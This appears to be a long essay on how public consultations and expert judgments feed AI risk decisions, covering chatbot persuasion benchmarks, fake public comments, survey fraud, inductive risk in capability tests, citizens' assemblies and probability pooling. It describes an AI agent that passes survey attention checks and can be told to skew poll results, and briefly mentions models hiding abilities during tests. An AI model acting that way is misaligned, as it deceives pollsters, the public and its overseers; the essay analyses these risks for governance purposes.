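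The council could restrict its chatbot to a text that both sides have checked, and publish the conversations with names removed. But the chatbot could not then answer questions nobody had anticipated, and answering those is the main reason to use one. Publishing the conversations might also discourage residents from asking questions they thought were stupid.

### Measuring a chatbot against a deliberative poll

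An AI can change someone's mind without manipulating them, so a test of AI influence needs some standard of good influence. DeliberationBench uses the deliberative poll as that standard. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals that Americans had discussed in four such polls between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed some of the proposals, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel.

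The chatbots tended to raise support for the same proposals that deliberation had. There was no sign of this link in the control group, so talking to a chatbot about something else doesn't explain it. The six models had very similar effects. Unlike deliberation, though, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, but didn't test this.

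The result is mildly encouraging about ordinary chatbots that the researchers asked to be discussion partners. The experiment didn't include a chatbot set up to manipulate people, so it doesn't show whether one would score worse.

A biased chatbot could score very well on the test. Suppose deliberation changed support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and a chatbot changed it by 0, +1 and +2. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, although the chatbot left support for every proposal one point higher than deliberation did. If all three proposals would give AI companies more freedom, that extra point is the bias the test should detect. Comparing the average changes as well as the correlation would reveal it.

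The polls are also an imperfect standard. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into a briefing, and that no choice is completely neutral. A chatbot with the same slant as the briefing would score well. Half of the 12 topics come from the Meta forum, so a forum backed by an AI company helps define good influence for AI models, including Meta's own. Few of the American participants' opinions clearly changed in that forum, so for most of its questions the poll can't show which way a good influence should push. Random error of this kind tends to hide a link rather than create one, so it doesn't undermine the overall result, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to any single question.

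Hewitt and colleagues say that developers shouldn't train models to match the polls, and that a chatbot might disagree with a poll because the chatbot has better information. None of the proposals they used was about catastrophic AI risk, where polls would be weak evidence about the facts.

### Selecting and pressuring experts

An organiser can get a biased panel of witnesses without asking anyone to lie. British politicians did this in the early 1990s when they picked the most reassuring predictions about beef. A one-sided panel can also arise by chance. If three of ten qualified experts are seriously worried about altered records, and the council picks three of the ten at random, there is a 29% chance the panel will include none of the worried ones.

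Letting each side nominate witnesses avoids this, but it can make a fringe opinion look as if half the profession holds it. The council could reduce that danger by surveying a larger group of experts and telling residents how common each witness's view is. For long-term AI risk, though, the survey's results would depend heavily on which experts the council chose.

Employers and governments can also pressure experts. In 2009 the British government dismissed David Nutt, the chair of its advisory council on drugs, after he argued publicly that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than several illegal drugs. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Former employees are some of the few people outside an AI company who know how it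 tests its models, so such agreements could prevent a consultation from hearing from the people best placed to inform it.

The council could ask each witness whether any contract limits what they may say, and could take some evidence in private. Giving evidence in private protects the witness, but neither the public nor the company can challenge it.

### Deciding who speaks

A moderator can change a discussion just by moving on too soon. When a former housing employee mentions that nobody opens the altered records, the moderator might thank her and call on the next speaker instead of asking her to explain. The effect is hard to prove afterwards because there is no record of what she would have said.

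Automated moderators, such as the one on Stanford's platform, give everyone the same speaking time. But in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) object to AI moderators that enforce rigid speaking times regardless of context or emotion. They are also wary of software that softens harsh language. If a resident is furious that her family lost a home because of a false record, a polite paraphrase omits her anger, which is part of what the council needs to know.

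Recording the groups and rotating the moderators would make favouritism easier to detect. However, recording makes some people say less, and applicants who depend on the housing office may say nothing.

### Fake people in the count

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received over 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

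Both sides benefited from the fraud. A group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted 7.7 million fake comments against repeal, and a source that investigators couldn't identify submitted another 1.6 million. Slightly more of the fake comments therefore supported keeping the rules, but the commission still repealed the rules.

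The commission's chairman already favoured repeal, so Broadband for America did not need to persuade him. According to its documents, a large number of comments would give him "volume and intellectual cover". Faking responses to a consultation can be worthwhile even when the decision is already made, because they make the decision look popular.

Broadband for America had hired marketing companies to find real supporters. According to Law & Crime, most of the comments were supposed to come from people who agreed to join the campaign while signing up for free gifts, such as trials of "male enhancement" products. Instead, the marketing companies copied names and addresses they already had, and one used data stolen in a breach. One comment came from a man who had been dead for seven years. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but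 criticised them for ignoring warning signs. Three marketing companies paid a total of $4.4 million.

Schneier on Security (2021) pointed out that investigators caught this scheme because it was fairly crude, and that AI would make it possible to write millions of comments that seem genuine without much copying and pasting.

The Los Angeles heater case does not prove that this has happened, though it is often cited as proof. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed sending their emails, and three knew nothing about them. With so few replies, the share of supposed senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the five were typical. CiviClick sells AI tools for personalising messages, but its chief executive denies using them in this campaign.

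Three people had disowned the emails, but the story became exaggerated as people repeated it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on the subject, *SB 1159* (2026), quotes associations of local governments as saying that a consultant had used AI to generate the emails and that "many" people had disowned them.

It is also unclear whether the emails decided the 7-to-5 vote. People at the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it. But Klink said that almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court. Some signs of fraud are hard to dismiss, including an email that thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule his own staff had written. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people whose names appeared on similar emails said they had never sent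 them.

California's governor signed SB 1159 on September 30, 2026. The bill forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would. This distinction is sensible because the deception lies in inventing a participant rather than in getting help with the writing.

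The law leaves some gaps. Its ban wouldn't cover someone who copied names from a stolen list without using AI, as the marketing companies apparently did in 2017, although other laws might. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that AI developers must now provide, but the Assembly committee describes those as tools for images, audio and video, which would be little help with an email.

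Checking identities would stop more fraud, but it would also reduce honest participants' privacy. Californians can comment at local public meetings under an alias, and the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the committee that officials could hardly separate real bulk comments from fake ones without invading people's privacy. For example, a housing applicant may reasonably not want the housing office to know she complained about it.

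Agencies can judge comments by their arguments and ignore how many there are, so that a million copies of a bad argument count for no more than one. This favours groups that can afford lawyers and researchers, and it discards evidence of how many real people cared enough to write.

### AI models that answer surveys

A survey of randomly chosen people is harder to flood than a comment page, but many surveys use paid volunteers who sign up online. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that could take such surveys by itself. It kept a consistent identity, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to its supposed education. According to the abstract in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Westwood could also instruct it to push a poll's results in a chosen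 direction.

Very few fake answers can change a close result. If 480 of 1,000 real residents support the housing model, 41 fake supporters are enough to produce a majority of 521 out of 1,041.

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that survey companies designed their usual checks to catch inattentive people, so a capable AI model passes them easily. Real participants may also use a chatbot to answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific, a popular recruitment site, in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues and Hewitt and colleagues both recruited on Prolific, so some of the people whom AI models persuaded in those studies may have used AI to help write their side of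 the conversation.

The safest defence against fake participants is to select people from an official register or list of addresses and meet them in person. This costs far more per answer, so samples will be smaller and margins of error larger. A council may have to choose between a precise estimate that might include answers from fake participants and a rougher one that doesn't.

### Exaggerating to move the average

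Real people can distort a result too, by giving answers they don't believe. Suppose a council asks 100 people for the probability of an AI catastrophe and plans to act on the mean. Ninety answer 1%. The other ten want strict rules, so they agree to answer 100%, whatever they really think. The mean becomes

(90 × 1% + 10 × 100%) ÷ 100 = 10.9%.

Suppose 100 people estimate the probability of an AI risk. Ninety answer 1%, and ten answer 100% to raise the result. The mean is 10.9%, almost eleven times what it would be if everyone had answered 1%. The median, the middle answer when all are put in order, stays at 1%. It would be the same if the ten had answered 2%, so they gain nothing by going to the extreme.

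When most estimates are low, people can shift the average more by overstating a risk than by understating it. If ten people who wanted no rules answered 0%, the average might only fall from 1% to 0.9%.

The median fails when the honest answers are split. Suppose 48 people sincerely answer 1% and 42 sincerely answer 20%, and then the same ten people join in:

| Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
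| 90 at 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 90 at 1%, 10 at 100% | 10.9% | 1% |
| 48 at 1%, 42 at 20% | 9.9% | 1% |
| 48 at 1%, 42 at 20%, 10 at 100% | 18.9% | 20% |

In the last case, the ten raise the median from 1% to 20% because they move the middle of the group from one camp to the other. This is a realistic danger in consultations on AI risk, where informed people fall into camps that are far apart. The median also fails completely if manipulators submit more than half of the answers, as the fake commenters did in 2017.

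Even when it works, the median ignores honest minorities as well as dishonest ones. If the ten people at 100% had seen evidence that nobody else had, the median would still be 1%. The council should therefore publish all the answers and ask anyone far from the middle for their reasons. A group that has coordinated will have prepared reasons too, but at least other people can examine them. (How to combine honest estimates that differ is a separate problem.)

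### Writing the summary

Few officials will read thousands of comments, so whoever summarises them has considerable power. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which are about its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary might group those 200 under a general category such as "community impact" or leave them out. Weinberg also warns that AI summary tools tend to make people sound more united than they were, and that public bodies often buy the tools from private companies without using their right to inspect them.

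Hidden risks are especially easy to lose at this stage because often only one or two people know about them. The former employee's remark that staff never open the altered records could become "some residents raised concerns about accuracy". That would be true, but the council would not learn why the errors go unnoticed.

The organisers could show each participant how the summary had used their comment and let them object. That might take an hour with 24 residents, but 20,000 comments would require dedicated staff. For a large consultation, the council could test the software by adding a few unusual comments to a copy of the real ones and checking whether they appear in the summary. This would show whether the software drops rare comments, but not which real ones it had dropped.

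Chwalisz and colleagues criticise organisers who give a group's transcript to an AI model and present the result to the group as "what you said". They prefer to have a human facilitator check a first draft, which the participants then revise together. Members of the Snohomish assembly went further and wrote the recommendations themselves, but that would be very hard with more than a few dozen people.

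## Which questions belong to experts and which to the public

Even with a faithful summary of what the residents said, the city council has to decide which questions their answers should settle. The usual proposal is a division of labour between experts and the public. The argument for it has four premises:

- Officials can separate a decision about risk into factual questions and value questions.
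- Experts answer the factual questions more accurately than lay people do.
- Nobody is an expert on how much risk other people should bear, so those who would bear it should answer the value questions.
- The two sets of answers together are enough to settle the decision.

In the housing case, the testers would report that the model alters records in 30 of every 10,000 runs, the residents would say they could accept at most 10, and the council would reject the model until the company improved it. The residents would have real power without needing to understand how the model works. Most critics argue either that facts and values don't separate so neatly or that experts don't have all the relevant facts.

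### Two working procedures

*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 National Academies report edited by Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg, proposed an "analytic-deliberative process". Analysis means the systematic methods experts use to establish facts, and deliberation means discussion among officials, scientists and the people affected. Deliberation comes first, because somebody has to decide which harms are worth studying. Analysts then study those harms and report their results to the group, which discusses them and may ask the analysts a new question.

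The committee distinguished between doing the science correctly and choosing the right questions to study. For example, the housing testers may have measured the rate of altered records perfectly, but applicants mostly want to know whether anyone would tell them about an alteration. The committee also wanted deliberation to cover the analysts' methods and assumptions, so its process is much looser than the four premises suggest.

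In 1993, Ortwin Renn, Thomas Webler and colleagues described a stricter procedure that puts a different group in charge of each step. Organised stakeholders name the criteria for judging the options, since they have already thought about what is at stake. Experts rate each option on each criterion. Randomly chosen citizens then decide how much each criterion matters and recommend an option. Researchers had already tried the procedure on national energy policy in West Germany and on sewage sludge disposal in New Jersey.

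Suppose the tenants' union and the company name two criteria for the housing model, and the experts rate two options out of 10:

| | Speed | Accurate records |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the model as it is | 9 | 3 |
| Approve it with staff checks | 5 | 8 |

If the residents give the criteria equal weight, the model with checks scores higher, 6.5 to 6. If they give speed 70% of the weight, the model as it is scores higher, 7.2 to 5.9.

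Under this division, the experts have still made an unstated value judgment. The testers measured 30 altered records per 10,000, and someone converted that rate to a score of 3 out of 10. If the score had been 5, the model as it is would have won by 7 to 6.5 under equal weights. The council could avoid this by giving residents the measured rates and letting them choose the scores.

Imperceptible risks are also a problem in the first step, because stakeholders name criteria based on harms they know about. If no organised group has noticed a harm, it gets no criterion and the experts never rate it. Letting the testers and the citizens add criteria would help.

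### How much evidence is enough

A more general objection is that experts weigh values even when they report a plain finding. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before concluding that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question in that form.

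Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, using Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The pass mark in a dangerous-capability test is a good example. Suppose an AI company gives a new model ten hacking tasks to find out whether it could help an amateur carry out a serious attack. A dangerous model would solve each task with a probability of 70% and a harmless one with a probability of 30%, and before the test each kind is equally likely. The company has to choose how many solved tasks will count as dangerous:

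| Tasks solved to count as dangerous | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Best choice if a miss is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 62% | 0.2% | 50 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 4 or more | 35% | 1.1% | 10 times as bad |
| 5 or more | 15% | 4.7% | twice as bad |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 15% | half as bad |

The test can't determine which row the company should use. Picking six makes sense only if holding back a harmless model is worse than releasing a dangerous one, and few members of the public would agree with that. An engineer might still pick six because it is more than half of the tasks, which sounds neutral.

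A longer test would reduce both kinds of error, as Douglas explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, but it wouldn't remove the need to choose. It can also be expensive. She cites about $3 million for a two-year cancer study of just 200 rats.

### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should say how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. For example, a doctor about to vaccinate a child needs to be surer that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus than a vet about to vaccinate a pet monkey does, so no single verdict can be right for both. If the scientist gives them both the same probability, each can weigh it against how bad a mistake would be in their own case.

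In the hacking example, a model that solves four of the ten tasks has about a 16% chance of being dangerous. The company could publish that figure instead of a pass or a fail. A regulator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would hold the model back, while one who considers a miss only twice as bad would let the model through.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report a probability of 16%, he argued, the scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 16%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that the difficulties with his own view "may be fatal". The objection seems fairly harmless when the error is small, since few people would act differently at 14% than at 18%. But the error may be large, because the 16% depends on the assumption that half of such models are dangerous.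 If only one in ten is, the same test result implies a probability of 2%, and nobody has a track record of dangerous models from which to estimate the true proportion.

The philosopher Gregor Betz offered a defence in 2013 that doesn't require exact probabilities. Scientists can hedge a finding until it is beyond reasonable doubt. The testers could say, without weighing any consequences, that the probability is between 2% and 16%, depending on how common dangerous models are. Betz's example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which tells its authors to give a range when they can't justify a probability, and an order of magnitude when they can't justify a range.

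Philosophers have attacked this defence too. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims for its readers. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) answer a similar defence of value-free risk assessment, maintaining that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. One is between avoiding error and saying something useful. A probability range of 0% to 100% cannot be wrong, but it gives readers no information. How far to narrow the range depends partly on how readers will use it and what happens to them if it is wrong.

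### Judgments that come before the number

Douglas's main point is that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a result to report. In 1978 Richard Kociba and colleagues at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. US regulators relied on it heavily when setting limits. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers for the original study, for the EPA in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and reached a different tumour count each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed about how to classify some of the slides, so they took a majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

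A pathologist's decisions to call borderline slides healthy or cancerous can make dioxin look safer or more dangerous than it is. The usual remedy is to hide each animal's dose from the pathologist. That didn't fully work here because the two higher doses visibly damaged the liver, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups.

People who grade AI tests have to make the same kind of judgment. If the housing model corrects a misspelt name and doesn't mention it, one grader may count an altered record and another a harmless edit. A strict definition of an altered record might give 20 per 10,000 runs and a loose one 45. Jeffrey's proposal can't help with this, because the testers calculate a probability from a rate that already depends on the graders' judgment. The testers should publish both counts with examples of the borderline cases, because residents are able to say whether a silently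 corrected name bothers them.

Keeping values out of research as far as possible is still worthwhile. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, states the ideal as avoiding *significant* value judgments *as much as possible*, so a few unavoidable ones don't refute it. According to Bright (2017), in *Du Bois’ Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois thought that science could only play its proper role in a democracy if scientists kept their values out of it. If testers quietly raise their estimates because they want the public to be careful, the public loses the chance to decide how careful to be and will have good reason to distrust the next estimate.

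On the other side, Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise governments cannot, for practical reasons, avoid making value judgments. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) is harsher and calls it a pretence that officials can confine all concern about consequences to the political side of a risk decision. It adds that anyone with enough money can nearly always find a credentialed expert to defend a different method. An AI company that disliked a test result could easily find such an expert, because nobody has settled how to run these tests.

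*What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier, 2021) makes the most practical suggestion. It proposes that experts work out several policy packages, each for a different social goal, without committing themselves to any of them. The table of pass marks could be used this way, with testers calculating the rows and the public saying how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Officials can still divide the work between experts and the public, but they have to give the public the value judgments within the testing as well as those that come after it.

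### What the sheep farmers knew

The other main objection is that lay people know relevant facts that experts don't. The usual evidence is the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills. In June the government banned the sale of sheep from the affected area and expected the ban to last about three weeks. Its scientists had based that estimate on clay soils, which trap caesium. The acid, peaty soil of the hills left it available to plants, so sheep kept eating it. The last restrictions in Britain ended only in 2012.

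The farmers could not see or measure the caesium, but they knew how hill farms worked. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would bind the caesium, farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the hills would do badly in pens. The scientists later gave up the experiment for much the same reason. Officials also suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said no hill sheep would eat.

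Farmers also suspected that some of the contamination had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which had a serious fire in 1957, when it was called Windscale. Scientists insisted the caesium was from Chernobyl, but later accepted that about half came from other sources, including the fire and old weapons tests.

The case is strong evidence that the authorities should have consulted the farmers, but some people read too much into it. Scientists, not farmers, worked out the soil chemistry, and without instruments nobody could have found out which sheep were safe to eat. The farmers' advantage was that they knew the place where the experts had to apply their theory.

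The former housing employee has the same sort of knowledge about the council's offices, and there are probably many people like her. A nurse may know that colleagues click through warnings when there are too many, and a speaker of a language the testers ignored may know how people would phrase a dangerous request in it. Some people even have experience relevant to the risk of gradually depending on AI. When a ransomware attack shut down the Irish health service's computers in 2021, staff went back to pen and paper, so they know which jobs people could still do without software.

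Public input can also improve the model itself. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans for principles that an AI model should follow. A model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own. The result is modest and is not evidence about catastrophic risks, but bias is something the company could measure and would presumably have liked to fix by itself.

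Other AI risks seem to have no equivalent of the farmers. Nobody outside the technical field has learned from daily life whether a model is hiding an ability during tests, or whether training it differently would give it goals its developers didn't intend, and no one has experienced human extinction. A consultation on these subjects can find out what people value, but its organisers shouldn't expect participants to supply missing facts. They could still ask about the setting in which a model runs, since someone who has worked night shifts in a data centre may know whether anyone there would notice an alarm and switch a model off.

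### Fear as error and fear as value

Suppose the residents understand the testers' figures and still want to keep the model out. The council might think they are overestimating the danger or objecting to something the figures leave out. In the 2000s, legal scholars and psychologists had this argument about risk regulation in general.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued that people who vividly imagine a harm tend to neglect how unlikely it is. He had asked law students what they would pay to remove a small cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold difference in the risk had less effect on their answers when he described the cancer in gruesome detail. Sunstein wanted specialists, partly insulated from public pressure, to estimate the costs and benefits of regulation. He thought a democratic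 government should respond to people's values, including their concern about who bears a risk, but had no duty to act on their factual mistakes.

Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil replied in a 2006 review, *Fear of Democracy*, that people's beliefs about danger express their idea of a good society. In a dispute over gun control, one side fears shootings and the other fears being unable to fight back, and each fear goes with a view about self-reliance and the role of the state. A regulator who dismisses such fears as errors therefore also dismisses the values behind them. Experts' own outlooks also affect how they judge risk.

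Sunstein answered that Kahan and colleagues had described another source of error, not an alternative to explaining the public's judgments as errors. People's values may lead them to misjudge how many people a hazard kills, but those values don't change the number of deaths.

In 2015 Kahan and colleagues asked people in the United States and England to assess a study on climate change. Some had first read a call for stricter limits on emissions, and others had read about geoengineering (using technology to cool the planet). Those who had read about geoengineering were less divided over whether the study was valid. This supports Kahan's claim that people judge evidence partly by what accepting it seems to require of them. It also supports Sunstein, because the study's quality was the same whatever they had read.

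The council could use the same idea to learn why the residents oppose the model. It could ask half of them to estimate the danger after hearing about a ban, and the other half after hearing that the company would have to pay for independent audits. If the two groups' estimates differ, the estimates partly reflect views about the remedy. The council could also ask what result would change the residents' minds. A resident who would accept the model at 3 altered records per 10,000 is concerned about the rate, while one who would refuse it even at zero, because a person should decide who gets a home, has not misjudged a probability.

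Sunstein's position is strongest where experts have a measured answer and the public gets it wrong. It is much weaker for loss of control over AI, because there is no agreed expert answer to protect from public pressure. An insulated regulator would have to choose between groups of experts whose estimates of the probability of extinction differ about eightfold. The regulator's own attitude to risk would probably affect that choice, and insulation would only hide this value judgment from the people who will live with it.

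### Assemblies in 2026

Several writers proposed citizens' assemblies on AI in the summer and autumn of 2026. Xiyue (2026) makes the clearest attempt to say what such an assembly should leave alone. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* considers four tasks.

Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept. Xiyue's example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members took an emissions target as given and worked out proposals for meeting it fairly. Assemblies are badly suited to finding out what went wrong in a technical incident, because they are slow, their members usually lack the specialist knowledge, and the details might be dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials have to act before an assembly could meet, but the assembly can set limits in advance on what they may do and judge afterwards whether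 they kept to them.

This version of the division of labour is sensible, and a city could adopt it now. But limits set in advance also involve inductive risk. Suppose the residents tell officials to suspend the housing model if it alters more than 1 record per 1,000, and an audit of 1,000 files finds three altered records. If the true rate is exactly 1 per 1,000, an audit of this size will find three or more about 8% of the time, so an official who wants to keep the model running can reasonably attribute the result to chance. The residents therefore need to say both what rate they can accept and what the official should do when the evidence is unclear.

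An assembly judging officials afterwards would also need experts to explain what the officials could have known. Its conclusions could also have little effect if nobody has to act on them. Nobody had to act on the French convention's proposals, and in 2021 its members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated those proposals.

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, calls for a far larger, global consultation in her August essay. It would have three stages. First, AI models would interview people through the companies' own chatbots and draft a statement of what people want AI to do and never do. These chatbots already reach many people; ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February. Smaller online groups would then debate and correct the draft, with AI facilitators. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would follow, leading to a global assembly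 that could ratify or replace the earlier texts.

Landemore would mostly ask the public about values, such as what AI should never be allowed to do. But the first stage would put the companies in charge of collecting opinions about their own limits. She admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models may distort what people tell them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Her remedies include reporting results by region and having several models debate the draft to produce a record of the disagreements. The debate would help less if the models share the same bias.

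In September, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compared the race to develop AI to a stag hunt (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026). Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The stag represents a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to a country, racing is worth 2 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* expects 3*p* from slowing down and 2 from racing, so it should slow down only if *p* is above two-thirds. If it trusts its rival that much, it has reason to slow down without being forced.

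Landemore and Tang think this trust requires verification and a witness all sides believe. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. But evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds are unlikely to reassure a rival government. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

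An assembly could make the thresholds more credible, because its members would have no lead to protect, but it could not check whether a company had kept to them. Its members would depend on the evaluators' reports just as the housing residents depend on the testers, so a government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to trust the assembly's account of what they found. The comparison also assumes that each side prefers a shared slowdown to winning. If a government values racing at 4 instead of 2, it will race even if it is certain its rival would slow down. How Washington and Beijing rank these outcomes is a factual question that an assembly would struggle to answer.

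The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, the methods behind citizens' assemblies, and should study lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. One practical reason to agree is that assemblies disband after a few weekends, while companies release new models every few months. Unions, parties and campaign groups still exist when a company revises its thresholds. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring assemblies into international AI governance, is trying to make them easier to repeat and spent September designing a toolkit for communities that want to run their own.

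### Who sets the thresholds

For now, AI companies mostly set their own risk thresholds, though governments have begun to require them to have some. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define their own levels of risk and justify which they consider acceptable. A California law passed that September goes slightly further by defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But it covers any "material" risk of one without specifying a probability, and companies still choose the capability thresholds in their safety policies.

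Freese (2026), in *The Threshold Problem*, argues that putting numbers on a threshold makes a political decision look like engineering. A 1% chance of disaster means something different to someone with billions invested in going ahead than to someone who only shares the danger. This is a fair criticism of whoever chooses the 1%, but not of using a number. Without a number, a company can decide that almost any result is acceptable, and the public has no standard to hold it to.

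Someone also has to decide which harms get a threshold. Domino and Weedon (2026) point out in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that supposedly objective AI risks reflect people's choices about what to name and measure, and they worry that talk of future catastrophe crowds out attention to what AI is doing to people's rights now. A company's list of dangerous capabilities might include help with biological weapons but not false entries in housing records. Testing for the weapons risk would not reveal the false entries, so the public should have a say in what goes on the list as well as in the thresholds.

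Members of the public could not tell a company whether its model is able to carry out a cyberattack, but they could say how much delay they would accept for a better chance of catching a model that is. Surveys of acceptable risk show that people tend to give unstable answers when asked directly for an acceptable probability, so the company would do better to offer a choice between pass marks. In the hacking test, lowering the mark from five tasks to four would cut the share of dangerous models that get through from 4.7% to 1.1%, but raise the share of harmless models held back from 15% to 35%. An assembly could choose the mark after the testers explained how they got those figures and the company explained what each delay would cost. The company would have to publish that choice before it ran the test.

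## Combining expert and lay judgments into one decision

Suppose a government has to decide whether a company may release a new AI model. It asks four experts how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and they answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%. A public panel says it would not accept a risk above 1%. The experts have answered the factual question and the public has answered the value question, but the government still doesn't know whether the risk is over the limit.

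### Two ways to average

The obvious step is to average the experts' answers. A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

With equal weights, the result is (0.01% + 0.1% + 1% + 5%) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.5%. That is over the panel's limit, so the government would block the release.

A logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. With equal weights, the government multiplies the four probabilities of a catastrophe and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.266%. It does the same with the four probabilities of no catastrophe, which gives 98.451%. It then divides the first result by the sum of the two:

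0.266 ÷ (0.266 + 98.451) ≈ 0.27%.

That is well under the limit, so the government would allow the release. The pooling rule has decided the outcome.

The choice of rule matters much less for ordinary probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a meteorologist who is advising the governor of Florida about a hurricane and has three models, which give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool is about 31%, a difference that would change few governors' decisions. For the four AI experts, the linear pool is almost six times the logarithmic one.

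High estimates dominate a linear pool. If the other three experts had all said zero, the expert who said 5% would still have kept the average at 1.25%, which is over the limit. A logarithmic pool gives low estimates far more influence. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 50%. The logarithmic pool is about 3%, whereas the linear pool would be 25%. If a single expert answers exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is zero, whatever the others think.

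That influence makes sense when a low estimate means someone has ruled something out. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster under one of three beds. One expert checks the first bed, another checks the second, and each becomes almost certain that the monster isn't under the bed they checked. The linear pool gives the third bed a probability of 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 94.6%, which is much closer to what someone who had checked both beds would think. Logarithmic pools have also typically done better than linear pools on real forecasts.

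The forecasting studies on AI risk suggest, however, that the four AI experts may have started from different assumptions rather than seen different evidence. If the government considers each expert equally likely to have the right assumptions, the rules of probability lead to the linear pool, because there is a one-in-four chance that the risk is 5%, a one-in-four chance that it is 1%, and so on. Logarithmic pools did better on real forecasts, but people later learned the answers to those, so they are weak evidence about this case. On balance, the linear pool seems easier to justify here, but it can let one alarmed expert block the release.

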